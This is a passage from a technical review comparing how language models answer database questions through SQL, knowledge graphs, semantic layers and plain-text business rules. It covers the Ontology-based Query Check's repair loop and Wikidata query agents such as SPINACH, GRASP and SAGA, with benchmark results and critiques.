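GPT-4 only has to match "the agents that sold them" in the question with `soldByAgent`. The mapping defines `soldByAgent` with a SQL query that joins the same two tables and keeps the rows with the code `'AG'`. Whoever wrote the mapping had already done the hard part of the question, and the software inserted the join and the filter into the final query.

Of the benchmark's 43 questions, 19 mention agents or policy holders, including nine of the ten that retrieve records from more than four tables. Most of these questions depend on a role code that GPT-4 could only guess when writing SQL.

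Missing codes do not explain every failure. Seven of the ten hardest calculations mention neither agents nor policy holders, and GPT-4 got all seven wrong in SQL too. They mostly add up a claim's loss payments, loss reserves, expense payments and expense reserves. Each of these has its own table, but that table contains only identifiers, and the amounts are in a separate claim amount table. A careful reader of the definitions could work out how to connect the identifiers to the amounts. The ontology makes this easier by linking each claim to a loss payment and each loss payment to an amount.

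### Graph, query language or stated meaning

Sequeda and colleagues acknowledge that one could call their result predictable, because the knowledge graph contains all the context that the questions need. They wanted to measure how much that context helps, and they conclude that companies should invest in it, ideally with "a knowledge graph architecture". The experiment supports investing in context better than it supports using a knowledge graph to provide it. GPT-4 was never tested writing SQL with the role codes and business terms in the prompt, so the experiment cannot separate the value of the graph from the value of the information in it.

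GPT-4 did better with the knowledge graph in the insurance test even though models seem less familiar with SPARQL than with SQL, so the query language is unlikely to be the cause. *SM3-Text-to-Query* (2024) stored the same synthetic medical records in four kinds of database and asked models to query each one. With only the schema in the prompt, the best model scored 47.05 percent in SQL and 3.3 percent in SPARQL. Worked examples helped far more in SPARQL, which suggests that the models didn't know the language well. The researchers suspect a lack of training data, since in August 2024 the programming forum Stack Overflow had 673,000 posts about SQL and 6,000 about SPARQL. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) concludes that reliability depends on how rich the schema or ontology is, not on the query language.

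An earlier test by Fitch and Kurtz, described in *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026), points the other way. Their system answered all 21 questions about neuroimaging data over an ontology, but only 43 percent over a SQL schema that a program had generated from that ontology. Copying the ontology's annotations into the schema as comments raised this to only 57 percent, or three more questions. The form of the description seems to have mattered here as well as its content. But the test was small, and the researchers had designed the ontology, unlike the SQL schema, for questions in ordinary language.

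### The 2026 rerun by dbt Labs

Another vendor, dbt Labs, had already tried the insurance questions without RDF, using the "semantic layer" it sells. In this layer, a company defines its metrics, such as total premiums, and the dimensions by which users can break them down, such as policy number. The language model picks a metric and dimensions for each question, and a program called MetricFlow then writes the SQL, including all the joins. dbt Labs calls the layer an ontology, but it has no triples, OWL axioms or SPARQL.

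dbt Labs' *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs* (2023) describes a first attempt, made within days of the data.world paper. It covered only the 11 calculations that need at most four tables. MetricFlow couldn't express three of them, because they needed a longer chain of joins than it supported. On the other eight, GPT-4 was right 83 percent of the time. Counting the three as failures gives about 60 percent, not far from the 66.9 percent that Sequeda and colleagues reported for these 11 questions with SPARQL. dbt Labs had also added descriptions in ordinary language to its definitions, and found that one such description took several questions from 0 to 100 percent. When a reader suggested that the added knowledge mattered more than the choice between SQL and SPARQL, dbt Labs agreed.

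In early 2026 the company repeated the test with newer models, running each of the 11 questions 20 times. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, report these scores:

| | SQL, GPT-4 (2023) | SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Semantic layer, GPT-4 (2023) | Semantic layer, both newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight questions within the layer's scope | 26.9% | 62.5% | 51.2% | 83.1% | 100% |
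| Three questions outside it | 48.3% | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 11, original tables | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% | 60.5% | 72.7% |
| All 11, after remodelling | not tested | 90.0% | 84.1% | not tested | 98.2% (Sonnet), 100% (Codex) |

SQL on the original tables improved from 32.7 to 64.5 percent with no added context, so part of the 2023 gap came from the limits of GPT-4. Across all 11 questions, the semantic layer's lead over SQL shrank from 28 points to 8.

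Ganz and Perigaud then asked a language model to add the fewest tables that would let the semantic layer answer every question. It added three, which join some of the original tables in advance. With these, the layer could cover all 11 questions, and its accuracy rose to almost 100 percent. The accuracy of SQL also rose by 20 to 25 points, to between 84.1 and 90.0 percent, because the models writing SQL could use the same new tables. SQL therefore gained from ordinary relational tables with a clearer structure, without a graph or a semantic layer.

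The near-perfect scores deserve some caution because the new tables were designed to make these particular questions answerable. The 11 questions also come from the group on which SQL had done best in 2023. dbt Labs did not rerun the 20 questions that need more than four tables, so its results don't show whether newer models still fail on them in SQL.

### Refusing a question

The zeros in the table are refusals. If a question needs joins that the semantic layer can't express, MetricFlow can't build a query and returns an error. A model writing SQL has no such limit and attempts every question. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* points out that the model's score on the three out-of-scope questions depends on whether it happens to write correct SQL. Codex did so every time, so on those questions the semantic layer's refusals denied the user correct answers that SQL would have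 provided.

In exchange, the user does not get wrong answers. Ordinary accuracy ignores this benefit, a problem that Kalai and colleagues identified in benchmarks for language models. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and a refusal earned nothing, the semantic layer would score 72.7 out of 100 on the original tables with either of the newer models. SQL would score 29 if all its failures were wrong numbers rather than error messages. This scoring is more sensible than ordinary accuracy for figures in a company's accounts.

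Ganz and Perigaud say the SQL is certain to be correct if the model picks the right metric and dimensions. Their claim that the layer "never silently returns wrong data" goes further than this, because a model that picks the wrong metric gets a correct calculation of something the user did not ask for. In a smaller preliminary run, Claude Opus 4.6 missed about one in eight of the questions within the layer's scope.

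### Deriving the context from the data

People wrote data.world's mapping and most of dbt's definitions. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) describes a system that produces most of this context itself. The system, from the company behind the query language PyDough, Bodo, answered the same 11 questions correctly on the original tables in all 220 runs, again without RDF.

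The system first examines the database once, counting the values in each column, recording the common ones, and having a language model write a short description of the column. It also indexes the values so that it can connect a word in a question to the column that contains it. Because the system reads the data, it can find the code for an agent, which a model given only the table definitions would have to guess.

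In this test, a DeepSeek language model answers each question by writing queries in PyDough, a query language that follows named relationships much as SPARQL follows properties. A compiler turns the queries into SQL and reports an error if a relationship doesn't exist. The system writes three final queries and compares their results, and if they differ, a language model chooses among them. Each question takes about 11 model calls and costs 1.5 cents. The test shows that neither RDF nor a hand-built model is necessary for a perfect score on these questions, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the descriptions, the query language or the repeated attempts.

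### A plain-text description of the business rules

Holding the query language constant gives clearer evidence about the effect of stating what the data means. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested three models on 100 questions about a retail database with 25 tables. Each model answered in SQL under two prompts, with one attempt at each question per prompt. The first prompt contained only the table definitions. The second added a document of about 9,000 characters in which an analyst explained the data in ordinary language. No program enforced the document's contents.

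| Model | Table definitions only | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% |

On this test, a few pages of explanation made more difference than the choice of model. All three gains are statistically significant (p ≤ 0.0015), while the differences between models within each column are not. The percentages cover 99 questions because one reference query exceeded the database's memory limit.

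The document helped by supplying facts missing from the table definitions. The inventory table holds a daily count of the stock in each shop. Without the document, models often added up the daily counts and reported about a thousand times the real stock. The data also end in December 2009, so a query for "last quarter" based on today's date finds nothing. "Sales" means online sales unless the user says otherwise. Queries that get these facts wrong are still valid SQL, and their results may give no sign of the error.

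Rumiantsau and Fokeev work at Cube, which sells a semantic layer. Their test favors models given the document, because some questions have a right answer only under conventions it states. A model without the document can only guess at those answers. The analyst knew the dataset, though not the final wording of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged the answers, including its own, under both conditions, so any favoritism should largely cancel out of the gains.

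The data.world benchmark is biased in the same way, because only the graph condition had access to the role codes. In both cases the improvement measures the value of the information that the other condition lacked. People need such information too, as shown by BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark cited by Rumiantsau and Fokeev that comes with a short hint for each question. The hints raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9 to 54.9 percent and that of human experts from 72.4 to 93.0 percent, almost the same gain.

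Adding text can also make answers less accurate. In *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025), a full set of descriptions and other context raised the share of correct or nearly correct answers from 9 to 48 percent, but one component, a collection of domain knowledge, lowered it. The researchers suspect that irrelevant entries were the cause. In the retail test, about a third of the answers were still wrong with the document. Many of the questions behind those wrong answers needed statistics that the document didn't define, such as percentiles and correlations, or structurally complex queries.

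### What a formal ontology adds to a description

If a text document can produce gains of 17 to 23 points, a company does not need OWL or RDF to explain its data to a model. In the data.world experiment, GPT-4 read the ontology as text. No reasoner ran on the ontology, and no program checked the queries against its domains and ranges. Much of its value came from clear names such as `soldByAgent` and a mapping that translated them correctly. dbt's definitions and Bodo's metadata serve the same purpose in other formats.

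A model can fail to follow the rules in a document, and Rumiantsau and Fokeev did not test whether enforcing those rules in software would help further. *OGDA* (2026) offers some evidence that it would. The system uses an ontology to control how an agent, a model that calls tools and acts on the results, accesses a collection of data. It scored 73.0 percent on a data-analysis benchmark, while a general-purpose agent scored 56.4 percent without the ontology and 60.9 percent when it could read the ontology but didn't have to follow it. Reading the ontology therefore accounted for less than a third of the gain. The rest came with OGDA's own agent, which also differs from the general-purpose agent in other ways, so enforcement may not explain all of the remaining gain.

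Formal axioms are useful for enforcement because a program can interpret them. For example, a program can use the domain and range of `soldByAgent` to detect a query that uses the property backwards, which was one of the two mistakes GPT-4 made in SPARQL. Allemang and Sequeda later added such a check and a step in which the model repairs the query, raising accuracy on their insurance benchmark to 72.55 percent.

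## Checking generated queries against the ontology's rules

Allemang and Sequeda published the Ontology-based Query Check in 2024. It grew out of GPT-4's errors on the insurance benchmark, where its faulty SPARQL queries skipped a step in a chain of properties or followed a property in the wrong direction. Both mistakes attach a property to a thing of the wrong class. An ontology's domains and ranges define the right classes for each property, so a program can find such mistakes by comparing the query with the ontology, without running the query or consulting another language model.

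Using domains and ranges as tests is an older idea. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) cites a 2014 project by Kontokostas and colleagues, who translated axioms into SPARQL queries that search published RDF data for violations. In that project, domain and range tests found the most errors. Allemang and Sequeda check for the same violations in the query instead of the data.

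### From a query to a small graph

The WHERE clause of a SPARQL query is mostly a list of triples with variables in place of some subjects and objects. Replacing each variable with an identifier turns the list into an ordinary RDF graph.

Take the question from the insurance benchmark that asks for every policy number and the ID of the agent who sold the policy. Suppose the model writes this:

```
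SELECT ?number ?id WHERE {
  ?agent   rdf:type         in:Agent .
  ?agent   in:agentId       ?id .
  ?agent   in:soldByAgent   ?policy .
  ?policy  in:policyNumber  ?number .
}
```

The third line is backwards, because `soldByAgent` runs from a policy to an agent. The checker turns the four lines into four triples:

```
q:agent   rdf:type         in:Agent .
q:agent   in:agentId       q:id .
q:agent   in:soldByAgent   q:policy .
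q:policy  in:policyNumber  q:number .
```

These triples describe no real agent or policy. They record only how the query uses the ontology's classes and properties. The checker stores them in one named graph and the ontology in another, so that a SPARQL query can compare the two. Each rule for the WHERE clause is a query of this kind. In simplified form, the domain rule looks like this:

```
SELECT ?s ?p ?domain ?class WHERE {
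  GRAPH :query    { ?s  ?p        ?o .
                    ?s  rdf:type  ?class }
  GRAPH :ontology { ?p  rdfs:domain  ?domain }
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    GRAPH :ontology { ?class  rdfs:subClassOf*  ?domain }
  }
}
```

The rule matches a subject with a stated class and a property with a stated domain. It then checks whether a path of subclass links leads from the class to the domain, where the asterisk allows any number of steps, including none. If no path exists, the rule returns a row, which here contains `q:agent`, `in:soldByAgent`, `in:Policy` and `in:Agent`. The program inserts these values into an English sentence template to report that the domain of `soldByAgent` is Policy, but its subject `?agent` is an Agent, which is not a subclass of Policy.

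### The rules

Six rules apply to the WHERE clause. In this table, *x*, *y* and *z* are things in the query, and *p* and *q* are properties. Two classes are "compatible" if they are the same or one is a subclass of the other.

| Rule | Pattern in the query | Flagged unless |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | *x p y*, and *x* has type *C* | *C* is the domain of *p* or a subclass of it |
| Range | *x p y*, and *y* has type *C* | *C* is the range of *p* or a subclass of it |
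| Double domain | *x p y* and *x q z* | the domains of *p* and *q* are compatible |
| Double range | *x p z* and *y q z* | the ranges of *p* and *q* are compatible |
| Domain against range | *x p y* and *y q z* | the range of *p* and the domain of *q* are compatible |
| Undeclared property | *x p y* | the ontology contains *p* |

The domain and range rules work only if the query states a type, and many queries don't. The next three rules compare properties with each other instead. Suppose the model had left out the line that makes `?agent` an Agent, and the ontology gives `agentId` the domain Agent and `policyNumber` the domain Policy. The double-domain rule would still detect that one variable has both an agent's ID and a property that only policies have. The domain-against-range rule would also flag the query, because `soldByAgent` leads to an agent and the query then looks up that agent's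 policy number.

Queries that skip a step produce similar conflicts. The insurance ontology links a claim to a loss payment and the loss payment to an amount. A query that takes the amount directly from the claim gives the claim a property that belongs to loss payments.

The rules need at least two pieces of information about a variable's class to compare, so a query whose only line is `?a in:soldByAgent ?b` passes whether the model used `?a` or `?b` for the agent.

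Two further rules apply to the SELECT clause, which lists the columns the user will see in the result. If the query selects `?agent` itself, the user gets a column of web-style identifiers, which mean little to most people. The query should instead return a readable value, such as the agent's ID.

### Up to three attempts at a repair

When a rule finds a violation, the program sends the explanation to the language model and asks for a corrected query. In the example, the model only has to swap the subject and object in one line:

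```
SELECT ?number ?id WHERE {
  ?agent   rdf:type         in:Agent .
  ?agent   in:agentId       ?id .
  ?policy  in:soldByAgent   ?agent .
  ?policy  in:policyNumber  ?number .
}
```

The program checks the new query with the same rules. If the query passes, the program runs it. If not, the model gets the new explanation and tries again. After three unsuccessful rounds, the system reports the result as "unknown".

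The explanation identifies the conflict but not the right query, and the model can remove a conflict without answering the question. If it deleted the `soldByAgent` line, the remaining query would violate none of the rules for the WHERE clause, but it would pair every agent with every policy because nothing would connect them.

*Symbolic Separation* (2026) describes a system for analysing operational data that limits this risk in one of its repair steps. In that step, the model may change only the SELECT and GROUP BY clauses, not the WHERE patterns or filters. This protects the parts of a query that are already right, but the step could not reverse `soldByAgent`. In a separate step, the model regenerates a query that fails an ontology check.

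### Results on the insurance questions

Allemang and Sequeda tested the check on the same 43 questions as before. data.world (2024) reports the accuracy of the model's first attempts and of its final answers:

| Type of question | First attempt | After checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, up to four tables | 51.2% | 76.7% |
| Calculation, up to four tables | 69.8% | 75.1% |
| Retrieval, more than four tables | 17.2% | 76.3% |
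| Calculation, more than four tables | 28.2% | 60.6% |
| All 43 | about 43% | 72.55% |

The 43 percent is an average of the four groups, weighted by the number of questions in each. Another 8 percent of the final results were "unknown", which leaves an error rate of 19.44 percent.

Accuracy rose most on retrieval questions that need more than four tables. These require long chains of properties, so the model has many chances to skip a step, and the rules can compare many pairs of properties. Accuracy on calculation questions that need up to four tables rose by only five points, because the model already did fairly well on them and the rules for the WHERE clause do not check arithmetic.

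The check improved the result by about 30 points over the first attempts in the same test. The gain over the 54.2 percent from the 2023 test of the same graph is only 18 points, because the first attempts in this test were worse than that. data.world, which sells the check as part of a product, advertises a 4.2-fold improvement. That figure compares the final result with GPT-4 writing SQL, so it includes what the model gained from the ontology before any check.

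Rules for the WHERE clause prompted 70 percent of the repairs, and most of those involved a property's domain. Rules for the SELECT clause prompted the other 30 percent. Some of the SELECT repairs may have made answers more readable without correcting any fact. They could still raise the score, because answers that give internal identifiers instead of claim numbers count as wrong on the benchmark.

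These results don't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of trying again. GPT-4's output varies from run to run, so a second attempt will sometimes succeed whatever the feedback. A useful comparison would be to ask the model to check its work without giving it feedback from the rules.

Running the query also reveals some of the same mistakes. No agent in the graph is the subject of `soldByAgent`, so the backwards query returns no rows, and a program could prompt the model to try again whenever a result is empty. Orzechowski and colleagues argue that before using any ontology check, developers should compare it with this simpler method. Unlike an empty result, the check can identify which line is wrong, and it can catch a faulty calculation that still returns a value. For example, a SPARQL query that counts policies returns 0 if its pattern matches nothing, and a user could easily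 take that as a fact.

### Flags on correct queries

The overall accuracy doesn't show how many correct queries the check flagged. Suppose 43 of 100 first attempts are right, and a check flags 38 of the 57 wrong ones and none of the right ones. If the model repairs 30 of the flagged queries and gives up on the other 8, the result is 73 right answers, 8 unknown and 19 wrong.

Another check might flag 50 of the wrong queries and 20 of the right ones. The model repairs 36 of the 50 wrong queries, gives up on 4 and leaves 10 wrong. It rewrites 14 of the 20 right queries without introducing errors, makes 2 wrong and gives up on 4. The total is again 73 right, 8 unknown and 19 wrong. These invented figures are close to the published ones, and readers cannot distinguish the two checks from the published figures alone.

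False alarms are likely because the Query Check's rules are stricter than the ontology. Under the open-world assumption, a thing can be both an agent and a policy unless the ontology makes the two classes disjoint. The Query Check treats any two classes as incompatible unless one is a subclass of the other, even if no axiom makes them disjoint.

This assumption suits the insurance ontology fairly well, because the ontology is small and nothing is both a policy and an agent. But an insurance agent can also hold a policy. Suppose a graph has one identifier for each person, whatever their role, and a user asks which agents are also policy holders. The correct query uses one variable for both the agent who sold a policy and the holder of a policy. If neither the agent class nor the policy holder class is a subclass of the other, the double-range rule flags this query, and the model must abandon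 it or end with "unknown".

Properties with several domains cause a related problem. Under W3C's definition of RDF Schema, the subjects of such a property belong to all of those classes. A publisher who lists Policy and Claim as domains may have meant that a subject can belong to either one. The domain rule tests each domain separately, so a query that uses the property on a policy fails the test for Claim. The check then counts an error in the ontology as an error by the model.

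*Semantic Query Integration With Reason* (Seifer, Leinberger and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that builds SPARQL into a programming language and checks the types in a query using description logic, the logic behind OWL. The method doesn't assume that classes are incompatible. According to Orzechowski and colleagues, it rejects a query only if the result must be empty on any database. It would accept the question about agents who hold policies. Without a disjointness axiom, it would also accept the backwards `soldByAgent` query, because the ontology allows something to be both an agent and a policy. The Query Check's assumption lets it catch more mistakes with a simple ontology, but also causes false alarms.

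The rule against undeclared properties has a different weakness. It flags correct queries when the data itself uses undeclared properties. In a 2010 crawl of published RDF data that Orzechowski and colleagues cite, 14.3 percent of the triples used a property that none of the crawled vocabularies defined. This problem is unlikely to have affected the insurance test, because the researchers wrote the ontology and the mapping to the data themselves. But most users of a public graph have to use its ontology as it is. When Orzechowski and colleagues ran the published rules on models' answers from the protein database UniProt, the first six flagged 22.1 percent of the correct answers and all eight flagged 90.2 percent.

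Conversely, an ontology may declare a property for which the graph has no data. A query that uses this property can satisfy every rule and still return nothing. NaVQA, a 2026 system that queries relational databases through an ontology, deals with this by limiting the model to terms that the underlying data support.

### Parts of the query that the rules ignore

The rules for the WHERE clause check only its triples, not filters, grouping or arithmetic. A query with the wrong date range or an average in place of a sum passes as long as its triples fit the ontology. The rules also do not detect a wrong choice between two suitable properties. For example, many of the harder insurance questions require adding loss payments and loss reserves. If the model uses the payments twice and omits the reserves, the query still passes because every class in it is correct.

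A checker that ignores a query's structure can also raise false alarms. In SPARQL, UNION combines the results of alternative patterns. A query might use `?x` for a policy in one branch and for a claim in the other, which is valid because no single thing has to match both. If the checker puts the triples from both branches into one graph, `?x` appears to be both a policy and a claim.

### Wind turbine inspection reports

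Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel have since applied the method to inspections of wind turbine gearboxes. Engineers record damage in written reports, which are hard to search as a collection. *Ontology-Grounded Large Language Models for Reliable Querying of Wind Turbine Inspection Knowledge* (Verstraeten, Chesterman and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns the tables in these reports into a knowledge graph. Each finding in the graph has a severity, a place in the gearbox and a link to its source report. The researchers wrote the core schema and the list of fault types by hand, and the program generates the rest.

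CodeLlama-13B, a fairly small language model, writes the SPARQL queries and runs on the researchers' own computers to keep the reports confidential. Its prompt contains the schema and the most similar examples from a pool of 106 questions with correct queries. A program then fixes simple errors in the generated query, such as missing prefixes. Next, a version of the Query Check examines the classes and properties and looks for variables that the query uses but never connects to the data.

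One repair shows how that extra rule helps. A user asked for findings about three particular turbines, and the model wrote a filter on a variable called `?aboutTurbine`, which no triple in the query mentioned. In SPARQL, such a filter rejects every row, so the query would have returned nothing. The check, which did not need an ontology to find this mistake, reported that the variable had no value. The model then added a triple that retrieves each finding's turbine and filtered on that instead.

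The researchers tested the system on 50 questions that were not among the examples. The model wrote a query for every question, and 96 percent of the queries ran without an error. The check flagged five queries, and the model repaired three of them. The researchers did not run the test without the check, but the check could have improved at most those three queries, so the schema, the examples and the automatic fixes must account for most of the system's performance.

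Only 38 percent of the answers matched the reference answer exactly, but the mean F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 0.94. Verstraeten and colleagues conclude that most of the mismatches were minor, such as an extra or missing value. That is plausible, since 44 of the 50 answers had a perfect F1 score. However, the published breakdown by difficulty implies a mean F1 of about 0.91 and exact matches on 32 percent of the questions, which does not agree with the totals.

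The F1 scores may also be too high, as one failed question suggests. The question was how many findings each turbine has. The model correctly matched each finding to its turbine's identifier and counted the findings, but it left out a last line, `GROUP BY ?turbineId`, which would have counted each turbine's findings separately. The endpoint therefore returned one row with the total for all turbines instead of 15 rows with one count each. The query passed the check and ran without an error. The scoring program gave it a precision of 1.0, which means it marked the single row as correct, although the number in that row was not the count for any one turbine.

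### Why a query that runs can still be wrong

Neither the endpoint nor the ontology check receives the user's question, so the 96 percent measures only how often the system produced a usable query, which can still return a wrong answer.

Some errors lie only in how the parts of a query fit together. Mohr, Dujany and Freitas (2026), in *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL*, give the example of a user who asks which organisations own stakes in unlisted companies with headquarters in the same country as their own. The central triples of a query might look like this, in an invented vocabulary:

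```
?org      ex:ownsStakeIn    ?company .
?org      ex:headquarters   ?country .
?company  ex:headquarters   ?country .
```

Repeating the variable `?country` requires the two countries to be the same. If the model writes `?country2` in the last line, the query returns organisations with stakes in companies anywhere. The query still runs, and every class and property is correct, but the results include many wrong organisations along with all the right ones.

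Finding such an error requires comparing the query with the question. In the system that Mohr and colleagues built, a language model does this and looks for mismatches. It decides whether the mistake arose in choosing the properties, assigning the variables or assembling the query, adds an instruction to the prompt for that stage, and repeats the work from there. This raised F1 scores by 2.27 to 3.33 points. Unlike the fixed rules of the Query Check, a model that reviews a query can misread the question.

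## Querying Wikidata without inventing identifiers

The insurance ontology has only 11 classes, so it fits in a prompt and a model can copy the names it needs. Wikidata is much too large for that. *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026) reports about 20 billion triples describing more than 120 million items (Wikidata's word for the things in its graph). A model that writes a Wikidata query has to either recall each identifier or search for it.

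Language models are bad at recalling Wikidata identifiers because these are opaque codes, such as Q937 for Albert Einstein. Models have memorised some of them, and *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) found real Wikidata identifiers in queries that models wrote for an imaginary graph. But in a test cited by *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, fine-tuning (further training on examples) reached 61 percent on DBpedia, where identifiers are readable names, and only 13 percent on Wikidata.

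### One wrong number in a query

Walter and Bast (2026), in *GRISP*, work through the question "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?" The correct query is short:

```
SELECT ?place WHERE {
  wd:Q104123   wdt:P57   ?director .
  ?director    wdt:P19   ?place .
}
```

Q104123 is the 1994 film, P57 is the property "director" and P19 is "place of birth". The query returns Knoxville, where Quentin Tarantino was born. Here is the same query with a different item:

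```
SELECT ?place WHERE {
  wd:Q351718   wdt:P57   ?director .
  ?director    wdt:P19   ?place .
}
```

Q351718 also has the label "pulp fiction", but it refers to the cheap popular writing that gave the film its name. The query runs but returns nothing, because a kind of writing has no director. If the model had written Q214801, which is *The Truman Show*, the query would have returned the birthplace of that film's director, Peter Weir, and the user would have seen a plausible city. Wikidata numbers its more than 120 million items in sequence, so a number made up by a model often belongs to a real item.

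A Wikidata query needs the right structure as well as the right identifiers. In *GRASP*, Walter and Bast (2025) give the example of asking who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. One triple can't hold a person, a position and two dates, so Wikidata has a separate node for each term of office, with the position and dates attached. The query also has to allow for a missing end date, in case the governor is still in office. "Governor of Ohio" is a single item, Q17989863, so searching for "governor" and "Ohio" separately doesn't work. In Walter and Bast's experience, a model without tools can usually reproduce Wikidata's structure for terms of office, because many queries use it, but it invents the identifier for the governorship and almost always gets it wrong.

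### SPINACH, an agent that looks things up

Liu, Semnani and colleagues (2024), in *SPINACH*, built an agent that works roughly as a human expert would. At each step, the model (GPT-4o in their tests) writes a short note about what to do next and picks one of five actions:

- search Wikidata for an item or property by name
- open an item's entry and read its triples
- look at examples of how Wikidata uses a property
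- run a SPARQL query
- stop, which makes the last query the final one.

A program carries out the action and adds the result to a history that the model reads before its next step. To keep the history short, the program shows only the first and last five rows of a long result, and a separate model call removes irrelevant lines from an item's entry.

In one example, the question is which instruments people play who studied at the University of Washington and are affiliated with its School of Music, and how many people play each. The agent needed 13 actions. It first looked up some properties and items, then wrote the whole query at once, including a number that it had not looked up. The number was invented and the query failed. The agent then ran simpler queries to test its assumptions, opened an item's entry, found the mistake and wrote a query with these central triples:

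```
?student   wdt:P1303   ?instrument .
?student   wdt:P1416   wd:Q98035717 .
?student   wdt:P69     wd:Q219563 .
```

The model invented an identifier even though it had access to a search tool. The failed query exposed the error. If the invented number had belonged to another school with musicians among its members, the query could have returned rows, and the agent would have had less reason to check the identifier.

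The program also intervenes if the model keeps repeating an action, or if it stops when its last query returned nothing. It goes back to an earlier point and lets the model try a different route, within a limit of 15 actions plus 15 discarded ones. This fixes many broken queries, but it also makes it hard for the agent to conclude that Wikidata doesn't have the answer.

### Exact match and F1

Liu and colleagues published a benchmark under the same name, with 320 questions based on queries that Wikidata users had discussed in a SPARQL help forum. These questions are harder than most test questions. Their queries average 8.89 clauses, compared with 2.63 in WikiWebQuestions, an older benchmark of questions that people typed into a search engine.

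Exact match gives a query one point if its result agrees completely with that of the reference query and none otherwise. F1 gives partial credit:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct rows returned, FP the number of wrong rows returned, and FN the number of correct rows missing. Suppose the reference result has ten rows, and a query returns eight of them along with two wrong ones. F1 is 16/20, or 0.8, while exact match is zero. Liu and colleagues ignore extra columns, so a query may return a county's population along with its name. They average both scores over all questions. These are the results on the 165 test questions, in percent:

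| System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answering from memory | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o writing SPARQL without tools | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| WikiSP, a fine-tuned model | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| SPINACH agent with GPT-4o | 16.4 | 45.3 |

The agent's lead is convincing because two of the baselines had help. WikiSP received the correct items for each question, and Think-on-Graph started from up to 20 items taken from the correct answer. But the gap between 16.4 and 45.3 means that many of the agent's answers were only partly right. Someone who gets a list of 50 names can't easily tell that 10 are missing.

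The two scores are closer on easier benchmarks. The agent scored 63.1 percent exact match and 69.5 percent F1 on QALD-10, a set of questions with queries written by experts. WikiSP, which was trained on questions of the same kind as those in WikiWebQuestions, did slightly better on that benchmark (65.5 and 71.9 percent, against the agent's 59.9 and 70.3).

Search helped the agent more than any other tool. When Liu and colleagues removed it, exact match on the validation questions fell from 21.4 to 4.6 percent, and F1 from 46.4 to 25.3. The most common problem was a missed or misused property, which occurred in eight of a sample of 20 questions with an F1 near zero.

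### GRASP, an agent for any RDF graph

The SPINACH agent depends on Wikidata's own search service. GRASP needs only an endpoint and an index of names that a program prepares in advance, so the same agent can query DBpedia or a graph of street maps. GRASP also lets the model limit a search to the properties that a given item has or the values that a given property takes.

For the Ohio question, an agent with these tools might search for "governor of Ohio" and find Q17989863, then list triples that contain it and discover the nodes for terms of office. A trial query without dates would return every governor. The agent could then add the date conditions, run the query again, and submit it once the result made sense. Unlike the SPINACH agent, GRASP also lets the model cancel and explain why it found no suitable query.

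In a variant with feedback, a second call to the same model reviews the submitted query without seeing the steps that led to it. It can send the query back at most twice.

Walter and Bast report F1 but not exact match for GRASP. They also rescored the SPINACH agent's published answers on the same questions, at most 200 per benchmark:

| Benchmark | SPINACH agent, GPT-4o | GRASP, GPT-4.1 | GRASP with feedback, GPT-4.1 |
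|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-7 | 72.9 | 79.4 | 81.5 |
| QALD-10 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| WikiWebQuestions | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| SPINACH | 39.2 | 40.8 | 42.6 |

GRASP performs best, but it used a newer model, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from its design. The narrower searches seem to add little on Wikidata. With the open model Qwen2.5 72B, F1 on the SPINACH questions was 17.3 when the agent could only run queries, 27.4 when it also had ordinary searches, and 27.6 when the narrower searches were added.

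GRASP still invents identifiers. Walter and Bast found that the model tends to skip the property search and make up a property, even after several queries have failed. They tried returning an error message whenever a query used an identifier that hadn't appeared in an earlier tool result, and the first results were encouraging. This check would have caught the invented number in the University of Washington example before the query ran. It can't catch a wrong identifier that the model picks from search results.

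### Results from 2026

The newest comparison gives all the agents the same model. Zhang and Tsuda (2026), in *SAGA*, ran their own agent and several others with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The table gives scores in percent for two of their six Wikidata benchmarks:

| System | QALD-10, exact match | QALD-10, F1 | SPINACH, exact match | SPINACH, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without tools | 15.74 | 16.54 | 1.21 | 3.71 |
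| Repair with the Ontology-based Query Check | 31.85 | 33.88 | 2.05 | 4.66 |
| SPINACH agent | 39.69 | 41.64 | 8.33 | 17.00 |
| GRASP | 41.70 | 43.95 | 10.30 | 18.02 |
| SAGA | 48.04 | 53.04 | 6.45 | 20.60 |

On its own benchmark, the SPINACH agent's F1 was 45.3 with GPT-4o but 17.0 in Zhang and Tsuda's test. The choice of model evidently matters more than the choice of agent. The settings may also have lowered the score, because Zhang and Tsuda turned off random variation in the model's output, which the SPINACH agent relies on to try a different route after backtracking.

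SAGA compares an item's type with the domain of each property and removes the properties that don't fit before giving the list to the model. This filter removed about a quarter of the candidates, but also 38 percent of the properties that the correct queries needed. When Zhang and Tsuda removed all of Wikidata's domain constraints, the average F1 on four benchmarks fell only from 48.55 to 46.08, and F1 on QALD-10 rose. Most of SAGA's lead must therefore come from its other features, such as predicting whether the question needs a yes-or-no answer.

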